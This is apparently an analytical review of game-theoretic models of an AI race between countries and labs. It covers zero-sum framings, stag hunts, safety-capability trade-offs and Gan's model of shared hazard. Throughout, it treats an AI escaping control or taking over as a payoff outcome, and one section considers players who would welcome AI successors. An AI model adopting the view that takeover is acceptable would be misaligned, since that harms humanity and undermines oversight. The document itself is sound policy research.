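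How much a state cares about relative gains may also depend on its situation. Earlier work traced this concern to states' preferences, but Powell uses a simple model to link it to changes in the constraints they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on teaching the debate, argues that the degree of concern should be explained rather than assumed. On this view, a government wants a lead in AI because a rival with a lead could later threaten it. The government then has good reason to care about who wins but little reason to treat mutual ruin as a draw, since a state that seeks an advantage in order to survive gains nothing from parity if neither side survives.

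The same essay also offers an argument for the zero-sum view. When two states divide something, such as territory, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, and any later benefits of goodwill are separate. This applies to the rivals' bargain over each side's chance of winning, but not to the disaster itself, which would leave both with less to divide.

The effect of caring about relative gains also depends on the number of players. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, finds that this concern impedes cooperation between two actors, but much less if the game wasn't a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and less still with more than two competitors. Suppose that A and B share a discovery worth 1 to each of them and nothing to C, and that each of the three judges its own result against the average of the other two. A and B both score 0.5 and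 C scores −1, so A and B have a reason to work together even if they care only about their relative position.

Snidal's argument applies less well to disaster. If all three players suffer the same loss, their relative positions don't change, so players with purely relative payoffs would still be indifferent to it. Snidal also acknowledges that relative gains may affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central actors, which is roughly how people describe the United States and China in AI.

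### One side that welcomes AI successors

Some people might not consider a loss of human control a disaster. Someone who believes that AI systems would be worthy successors to humanity might be as happy to see them take over as to win the race. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. But someone who welcomes a planned handover might not welcome an AI that escapes its developers, and the view affects the race only if the people who run one of the developers hold it.

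If A dreads a takeover, with a = −4, strict competition requires b to be exactly 5. If B is only as happy with a takeover as with its own victory, then b = 1, and A can offer to let B win. This leaves B no worse off than a takeover would and spares A the disaster.

If b = 2, B prefers a takeover to its own victory, and the two sides rank the three outcomes in exactly opposite orders. They still agree about some gambles. For example, both prefer a safe win for B to a lottery with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance of a takeover. A values the lottery at 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 and the safe win for B at 0, while B values them at 0.8 and 1.

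But this game differs from the usual mixed-motive race, because B no longer wants to avoid a takeover for its own sake and will give up the chance of one only in exchange for something else. If b is above 5, both sides prefer some lotteries that include a takeover to a safe victory for B. A race can therefore fail to be strictly competitive even when its players share no interest in preventing disaster.

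### A large prize or a small risk

An enormous prize or a small danger does not make the race zero-sum, though people often defend racing on those grounds. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 3, if the value of coming first rises from 10 to 100 while coming second stays at 2, a country that races alone gets 67.6 and the one that holds back gets 28.4. Each gets 51 if both hold back and 48 if both race, so both still do better by holding back together than by racing each other.

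Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would still gain 3 from a treaty that held, as it did when coming first was worth 10. But a country now gains 16.6 by breaking the treaty while the other keeps it, whereas with the smaller prize it would have lost 1.4.

A treaty is worth only as much to each country as the shared harm it avoids, so lowering the risk makes the treaty less valuable. Raising the prize leaves that value unchanged but makes the treaty harder to enforce.

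### Opposed incentives without opposed interests

A race can also share the incentives of a zero-sum game while both sides stand to lose from it. Suppose racing puts only the other country in danger, so that each loses 3 whenever its rival races, whatever it does itself. The RAND game without a shared cost then becomes:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 7.6 |
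| **Country 1 races** | 7.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

Racing gains a country 1.6 whatever its rival does, as it did without any harm. Neither country can reduce the harm it suffers, so the harm doesn't affect either country's choice. Both countries race, and each ends up with 3 instead of 6.

*Strategically zero-sum games* (Moulin and Vial, 1978) introduced a class that includes games like this one. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and Piliouras, 2023) defines a somewhat narrower class. A game belongs to it if one can make the game zero-sum by multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding an amount that depends only on what the other player does. The original game then has the same equilibria as the zero-sum game. In the example, adding 3 to a country's payoff whenever its rival races restores the constant-sum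 game in which every cell adds up to 12. Tewolde proves that, among transformations that change each payoff separately, these are the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game.

The RAND game with a shared cost fails this test because a country that races also endangers itself. But a developer that trusts its own safety work and fears only its rival's will see a race much like the one in the table above. If both developers think this way, each may fear a disaster and still see no reason to slow down. The claim that a shared risk cancels out of the timing of a race also depends on a player's own choice not affecting the harm.

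Observers can't safely infer from such behaviour that the rivals' interests are opposed. The incentives in the table are the same as those of two partners who each receive 1.6 for every country that races. The game is one of a kind that Marris and colleagues call Dominant. They prove that two-by-two games of this kind are equivalent in this way both to a zero-sum game and to a game in which the players always receive the same payoff. *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) studies the same double equivalence more broadly, including in games with more than two players.

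A trusted go-between that could only recommend what each country should do would not help either. Marris and colleagues show that adding to a player's payoff an amount that depends only on the rival's choice also leaves correlated equilibria unchanged. These are the patterns of play that a go-between could recommend without giving anyone a reason to disobey. In the example, each country would ignore advice to hold back, because racing gains it 1.6 whatever its rival does.

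A binding promise can do more. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) gives an example of a strategically zero-sum game in which a player who commits first does strictly better than in the best equilibrium of simultaneous play. This can't happen in a zero-sum game. In the race above, country 1 would gain nothing by promising to hold back unconditionally, since country 2 would race anyway. But if country 1 could bind itself to hold back if and only if country 2 does, country 2 would get 6 by holding back and 3 by racing, so it would hold back. In the constant-sum version, country 2 would get 6 either way, so the promise would achieve nothing.

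## Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken

People who think a disaster would ruin both sides mostly agree that mutual restraint is better for both than mutual racing. They disagree about when racing is the better reply to a rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if racing is better whether the rival races or holds back, a stag hunt if it is better only when the rival races, and chicken if it is better only when the rival holds back. If racing is never better, the game is harmony.

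### The same premises, opposite conclusions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. In a 2024 passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argues that any government that sees enough to fear superintelligence will also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent. He therefore expects arms control to be unstable, because "breakout" from an agreement is too easy.

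Hunter Ash, whose "winner takes all" line the same essay attacks, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without firing it, and deterrence depends on that. Ash says that building superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a country that keeps a treaty could not retaliate if its rival secretly built a system that works. Ash concludes that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

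In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. But they argue that a system that could overpower any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped. It could give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up, and control is hardest when capabilities grow fast. A rival that saw the system coming might also start a war to stop it. They conclude that informed states would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if they expected the other side to. They call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

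Katja Grace made a similar point in *Time* in 2023, comparing AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but someone who expects a clumsier neighbour to sprint may decide to sprint first. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace still holds that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish developer.

Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap, though. They say that a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval is enough to make both states prefer that neither builds. But both states also prefer neither building to both building in a prisoner's dilemma. For the game to be a stag hunt, the danger has to be great enough that a state would choose not to build even if it could build alone, and a merely non-negligible danger may not be.

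They are right that verification need not be perfect, but the payoffs determine how imperfect it can be. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build. It considers Chinese dominance exactly as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1), so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. In their illustrative payoff table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so each side would hold back if it saw more than a one-in-nine chance that the other would too. (Those are the payoffs if the column player's number comes first. In the usual order, the table would show harmony.)

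### How likely disaster has to be

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, works out where the switch comes. Each side either builds superintelligence or doesn't. Winning with a system that stays under control is worth W, losing to such a system is worth −W, and disaster is worth −|D| to both. The winner loses control with probability p. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and if neither does, nothing happens. The payoffs are then:

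- Both hold back: R = 0
- Race alone: T = (1 − p)W − p|D|
- Both race: P = −p|D|
- Hold back alone: S = −(1 − p)W − p|D|

P is larger than S by (1 − p)W, so racing is always the best reply to a racing rival unless disaster is certain. Holding back is the best reply to restraint when R is larger than T, which means p|D| > (1 − p)W, or

p > W/(W + |D|).

If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%, which is Ash's figure. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is the threshold, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. With W = 1 and |D| = 9:

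| Chance of disaster (p) | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | Borderline |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

The post also answers Ash's nuclear comparison. Its payoffs for a nuclear standoff also form a stag hunt: 0 if neither side strikes, −2 for striking alone, −4 if both strike and −5 for being struck without striking. Ash is right that nobody could retaliate against a superintelligence, but in this model a developer's own system is dangerous enough to discourage racing without the threat of retaliation.

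The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, since a side that races alone can't lose. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that mutual destruction no longer deters states once they consider losing sovereignty worse. In this model, that fear can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust a side needs to hold back. With p at 20%, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing were worth −10, slightly worse than disaster, the figure would be 81%.

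Trust also has to be high when p is just above the threshold. If p is 11% and the payoff for losing is again −1, each side would have to be about 90% sure that the other will cooperate. So a 10% risk may make a treaty possible in theory, but the treaty would be fragile.

According to the post, the threshold stays the same if the odds are uneven or if defeat hurts more than victory helps. The assumption that nothing happens if neither side builds matters much more. Suppose that a pause only delays the race, and that the later, more careful race still carries a 15% chance of disaster. The payoff from mutual restraint then falls from 0 to −1.35. Racing alone, with a 20% chance of disaster today, is worth −1, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. For restraint to remain an equilibrium in this example, the pause would have to cut the eventual risk from 20% to below about 11%.

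One commenter on the post objected that W might be as large as |D| or larger, since the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for its own values, while disaster "just kills everyone". The commenter first set this aside because real leaders don't reason that way, then noticed that ordinary self-interest could have the same effect. An ageing leader who gets superintelligence soon might live more or less forever instead of dying. The author replied that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account. The commenter expects them to start doing so at about the time they take extinction seriously.

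The same commenter thought losing might not be so bad, because the winner would probably share many of the loser's values. The author agreed that this matters when the risk of catastrophe is very low. If the gain from winning is larger than the harm from losing, both sides prefer a nearly safe race to no race, which makes the game deadlock.

### Who is ahead

In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, one state still wins if both pause, but it does so safely. Besides the winner's advantage W and the cost of catastrophe C, the model includes the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard, Δ, and a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the gap is zero. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). At σ = 0.1, that raises a 50%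 chance to 82%.

The 0.15 is the chance that the winner of a race causes a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance. Those surveys concern advanced AI in general, not the extra danger from racing, so setting the risk at 15% for a race and zero for a pause probably overstates the benefit of pausing.

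Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it prefers to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if its rival races. Depending on where C falls, the two states end up in one of four "worlds":

- In Preemption, the only equilibrium is a race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
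- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

For two states that are level, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds, with C in units of a safe win:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
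| 0.7 | 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, because there is less to gain by racing. Greater uncertainty, represented by σ, lowers them too. σ controls how much a lead or a burst of speed determines who wins. At σ = 0.2, racing against a pausing rival raises an even chance of winning only to 68%. Roussel and colleagues explain the uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas someone always wins.

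The first row of the table is close to the LessWrong result. If the LessWrong payoffs are rescaled so that a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0, a 15% risk makes restraint an equilibrium once C is above 2.3, compared with 1.6 here. The thresholds differ only because a developer that races alone is certain to win in the LessWrong model but wins 82% of the time here.

When one side has a large lead, both can pause without needing to trust each other. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88% of the time if both make the same choice. Once C is above 1.4, it pauses even against a racing laggard, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The laggard pauses in response only once C is above 3.6. Between those values the world is Subversion, and above 3.6 both pause.

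This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it to make its systems safe, but it doesn't show that a country should race to get the lead. Aschenbrenner assumes that the United States could pull ahead without China starting a war to prevent it, and that Washington would then spend its lead on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt both assumptions. They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American sprint could lead it to start.

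### Whether winning is decisive

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, arrive at the same game partly because they doubt that it would. They suggest that no single step in AI capability may be enough to dominate rivals, so the leader would have to be many steps ahead. Followers can copy the leader's methods or train on its models' outputs, and at the security levels of 2025, AI companies couldn't stop a determined state from stealing a model. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb data centres. An AI that rapidly improved itself might open up a large lead, but it would also be more likely to escape, and then no state would have the advantage.

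They present the argument as four versions of one payoff table. The numbers are only meant to show the order of the outcomes.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A decisive advantage is less likely | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
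| Cooperation reduces risk and brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The added danger in the second row does not change the game, because it lowers only the payoff from mutual racing. If a state that raced alone could also lose control, the payoff from racing alone should fall too, and the game might become a stag hunt even without doubts about decisive advantage. If the payoff from mutual racing fell to −1, the game would be chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to this case in a footnote, noting that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to race and that restraint by one side makes the other less likely to race.

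Root's one-shot prisoner's dilemma instead models whether two countries cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds possible "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Only the risks that build up over time tend to ease it.

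Aschenbrenner's racer speeds itself up, while Root's saboteur slows its rival down, so the two can't simply be treated as evidence for the same label. Sabotage may also be harder than the model suggests. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* considers the threat to cripple a rival's AI programme not credible.

### How the risks combine

Writing in Time magazine, Grace listed factors that could change the game, including how much the danger rises if more parties speed up. That factor can decide whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken, even when everyone agrees about the prize and the harm.

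In the RAND example, each country gets 6 if both hold back. A country that races alone gains 1.6 and its rival loses 1.6, and if both race, these changes cancel out. G is the private gain from racing, here 1.6, and c is the loss that the danger imposes on both countries. Racing could cause that loss in three simple ways.

| What causes the cost | c | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
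|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One racer causes all of it | 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| One racer causes all of it | 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | Stag hunt |
| Each racer adds c | 1 | 6.6 | 6 | 4 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Each racer adds c | 3 | 4.6 | 6 | 0 | 1.4 | Harmony |
| Only two racers together cause it | 1 | 7.6 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Only two racers together cause it | 3 | 7.6 | 6 | 3 | 4.4 | Chicken |

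In every case the game changes when c passes G. A country deciding whether to race compares G with the cost its own racing would add, which is the first racer's added cost if its rival holds back and the second racer's if its rival races. If one racer is enough to cause the whole cost, the second adds nothing, so racing is always the best reply to racing. If the cost arises only when both race, the first racer adds nothing, so racing is always the best reply to restraint.

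Political scientists have had much the same dispute about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) argued that not all such problems are prisoner's dilemmas, and that the right model depends on the good and the group that would benefit. *The Tragedy of the Commons as a Voting Game* (Bovens, 2015) recounts that some scholars model overuse of a shared pasture as a prisoner's dilemma, while others think public goods problems are often stag hunts or chicken.

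Which game AI developers are playing depends on where the danger comes from. If the first superintelligence prevents or defeats all later ones, as the LessWrong post assumes, only the winner's system matters, and a single racer is enough to create the danger. The author concedes in the comments that if a loser's system could also escape, the race could be a harmony game over the whole upper range of risks.

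Suppose both racers finish their systems, and each system has an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster. One system creates a 15% risk and two create 27.75%, so the second adds almost as much as the first. With G = 1.6, the game is a stag hunt only if the loss from disaster is between about 10.7 and 12.5, and harmony if the loss is larger. If each system instead has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the first adds 50 percentage points of risk and the second adds 25, and the game is a stag hunt for losses between 3.2 and 6.4. As the risk from each system rises, the second adds less relative to the first, and the game is a stag hunt over a wider range of losses.

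Roussel and colleagues' model is closer to the case where one racer is enough. With two level states and σ = 0.1, one racer creates a 12.3% risk, because it wins 82% of the time and fails in 15% of those wins. A second racer raises the risk only to 15%, so C has to be much higher before a state will pause against a racing rival.

The danger could also come mainly from the contest. Two developers in a close race may skip tests that either would run if it were alone, or their governments may go to war without intending to. The harm then arises only when both race, which can make the game chicken. The danger is probably a mixture of all three, and nobody has measured the proportions.

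### What a treaty would have to do

With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma however the racers' dangers combine, and a treaty needs penalties. The treaty is worth 1 to each country if one racer is enough to cause the harm or if it takes two, and 2 if each racer adds its own harm. A country that breaks the treaty while its rival keeps it gains 0.6 if a lone racer is dangerous and 1.6 if it isn't, so the expected penalty has to be larger than that gain. Inspections can help to impose the penalty, but without a penalty, a country that knows its rival is complying still does better by cheating.

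In the stag hunt with c = 3, the countries need evidence of each other's compliance, not penalties. Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful that countries can get this evidence, because they expect a superintelligence project to need data centres too large to hide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better algorithms and hardware could eventually make such data centres unnecessary.

In a harmony game, each country holds back even if it expects the other to race, so a treaty adds little. The obstacle would be a government that doesn't believe its own programme is dangerous. Safety research that both sides trust could do more than a promise, because a country that understood the payoffs would stop on its own.

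Chicken is the difficult case because both countries want to avoid a mutual race, but each wants to race while the other holds back. Inspections are of limited use, since a country that catches its rival racing still gets more by holding back (4.4) than by racing too (3), so its threat to abandon the treaty is hard to believe. A country that can convince its rival that it will race no matter what gets 7.6, so a reputation for recklessness is useful.

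The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* points out that the two countries can crash if neither gives way. In the randomised equilibrium of this example, each country races with probability 1.6/3, or 53%, so both race 28% of the time.

In chicken, a treaty could let one country race and require it to compensate the other. The payoffs add up to 12 whether one country races or neither does, so a transfer of 1.6 from the racing country would leave each with 6. The same deal would be a mistake in the stag hunt, where a single racer lowers both countries' payoffs by 3.

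## How much safety rivals give up to win

Developers choose how cautious to be when they decide how many tests to run before a release, how much computing power to give to safety research, and how long to wait when something looks wrong. Rivals who share a danger may therefore take some precautions but fewer than they would all like, and researchers have used several models to estimate how many fewer.

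### Capability minus safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, n teams race to create the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. As before, a team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where the enmity e is at most 1.

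The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 0.1, the best team is never more than 0.1 ahead, so any team could overtake it by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains one point, but leads of several points are common.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε.

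- Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. (With two teams, this is the chance that the rival is ahead by less than ε.)
- Winning rather than losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, since the AI is safe with probability s whoever builds it. The expected gain is therefore ε·se/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

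In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/µ = 1/n, or

s = µ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two teams, µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses s = 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

Both teams end up worse off by cutting safety. When they choose the same safety level s, each expects a payoff of s(1 − e/2), which is 0.375 in the equilibrium and would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. Their odds of winning are the same in either case, so both give up a quarter of their safety in pursuit of an advantage that neither gains. The teams share an interest in safety except at e = 2, where the race is zero-sum and the common safety level makes no difference to their payoffs.

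### What the teams know

Teams may know more than this. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1),

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk. A weak team would rarely have won anyway, so extra danger in the cases where it wins costs it little.

If every team knows every capability, only the gap Δ between the top two matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To match the leader's score, the runner-up has to accept a safety level of s − Δ, so winning would be worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as Δ is at least se, so the leader can afford a safety level of

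s = Δ/e

and no more. Two equally capable teams would take no precautions at all.

The table gives the risk of disaster with two teams and µ = 1.5.

| Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety will help them win. A team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in, including those where it is so far ahead or behind that a small cut wouldn't affect who wins. A team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close, can cut safety only where this improves its chances. The rival can do the same, so on average neither gains.

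Whether it is safer for capabilities to be public or private depends on the enmity between teams, e. When capabilities are public, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is at least e. If the highest possible capability, µ, is 1.5, this happens 11% of the time when enmity is 1 and 44% when it is 0.5. When capabilities are private and enmity is 0.5, a team takes full precautions only if its capability is 1.5, so public knowledge is slightly safer at that level of enmity.

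How much safety rivals give up also depends on how much capability matters, which is measured by µ. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 1, the risk of catastrophe is zero with no information, 5% with private information and 19% with public information. Under private information, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. Under public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

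In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the no-information case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now know much more. Public indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index compare their released models, but not their unreleased ones.

Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, µ = 1.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 70% with no information and 75% in the other two cases. The exception is when capability matters a lot and information is private. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most situations. They also recommend building trust between teams and favouring technical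 approaches in which skimping on safety saves little time.

### Adding luck

The higher score always wins in that model, so a team that cuts its safety by a hair can turn certain defeat into certain victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the result partly a matter of luck. Two states have scores k₁ and k₂, again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

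e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. They call m the decisiveness of the race. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the same as Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's history, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear.

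Decisive races are usually more dangerous, and they are the only races in which public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge. In a simulation with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge was safer until decisiveness reached m = 6. When luck matters more, two evenly matched states that know they are level gain little by cutting corners, so both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly, because those that believe they are behind still take risks to catch up. Having no information was never riskier than having private information.

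Secrecy may do little to reduce risk, even in decisive races. In the limit where the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% for these same values, whether information is private or public.

Nobody has measured m for AI. If capability follows fairly predictably from computing power and known methods, m is high, and evenly matched labs that can see each other's results are in about the worst position in the model. If the next advance depends on an idea that anyone might have, publishing capabilities should make the race safer.

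Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, as would happen if both states ran dangerous tests during the race. The more weight the loser's safety carries, the less safety both states choose. With no information and an enmity of 0.9, weighting both states' safety equally can lower the level they choose by 45%. Each state's precautions then reduce its own odds of winning, while part of the benefit goes to its rival.

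The weights here always add up to 1, so a larger weight for the loser means a smaller one for the winner, and a state controls less of the danger when it wins. In the two-action game where each racer adds its own danger, a second racer brought extra danger. This difference explains why the result here looks like the opposite of that game's, where a large enough danger made holding back the best choice whatever the rival did.

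One state's carelessness can also lead its rival to choose less safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that autocracies care less about a disaster than democracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocratic rival than against another democracy.

### Three labs and one hazard

These quantities are hard to connect with what a lab does. In a November working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead calculates the speed of a race in months and in shares of computing power.

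In Gan's model, three labs each own computing power that doubles every six months. Each lab permanently sets the share it spends on research that makes its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. The period that matters is what Gan calls the takeoff, which starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs spend 50% on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months.

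The hazard is the monthly rate at which disaster strikes, given that it has not struck yet. Part of it comes from using a model of a given capability, and accrues every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model with unknown properties, and accrues with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the standard rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If the hazard over the whole takeoff adds up to H, the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75% probability.

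Going slower therefore means a lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but the drawback is that it spends longer at each level. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. At the 18-month pace, V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. At a slow enough pace, it is close to zero.

Each lab wants to maximise the product of three things:

(chance of no disaster) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp).

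T is the month in which the lab completes the takeoff, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is the value of any lab if there is no disaster, Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Gan sets Π at three times B. A lab therefore gets 4B if it wins, B if a rival wins and nothing after a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. All three labs have strong reason to avoid a disaster, and their race is far from zero-sum. A lab with a year's lead over two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

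Suppose one lab speeds up enough to finish a month sooner. Its expected payoff rises by about 2.75%, with 0.25% coming from getting the money earlier and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. Speeding up also adds V/3 to the total hazard, since each lab's system contributes a third of it. This lowers every lab's expected payoff by a fraction V/3. The three losses add up to V, but the lab that speeds up counts only its own, which Gan calls the hazard externality. A racing lab will therefore accept another month of delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.3%.

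If a common rule set the same research share for all three labs, no lab would gain on another. The only reward for speed would then be the 0.25% from earlier income, and all of V would count against it. The labs' joint payoff is highest when they slow down until V has fallen to 0.25%.

| | V at which slowing stops | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
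| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the harm its speed does | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Gan's payoff formula gives each lab an expected return under the common rule about 3.3 times that in the race, with the same one-in-three chance of the prize. But the rule would not last if it were only a promise, because at the agreed pace, a lab that finished a month sooner than the others would still gain 2.75% and lose less than 0.1% to the added danger.

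Even with only 0.06% of the labs' computing power going to research, the takeoff ends in under six years, because that computing power keeps doubling. After 69 months it is about 2,900 times larger, so 0.06% of it is more than a lab's entire computing power at the start. Gan takes this growth as given, although labs that had almost stopped improving their models might struggle to pay for it. A rule that could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months would lower the probability of disaster only to 47%.

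The common rule is best for the labs but not for everyone, because it leaves out what customers gain from better AI and whatever a disaster would destroy beyond the labs' own value.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Racing raises the probability of disaster by 69 percentage points compared with the common rule. Gan asks how much of that gap comes from the contest for the prize and how much from the hazard externality. The answer depends on which is removed first.

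Awarding the prize by a lottery that ignores speed lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Making each lab count all the harm its speed does then closes the remaining 9%. In the reverse order, making labs count the harm lowers the probability from 75% to 33%, and the lottery then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the lottery closes 65% of the gap.

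The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large, including the gain from better odds of the prize. If either force is removed, the other causes very little racing. It would therefore be misleading to say that the contest causes 91% of the danger, since the externality accounts for 61% if it is removed first.

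Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of disaster at full speed.

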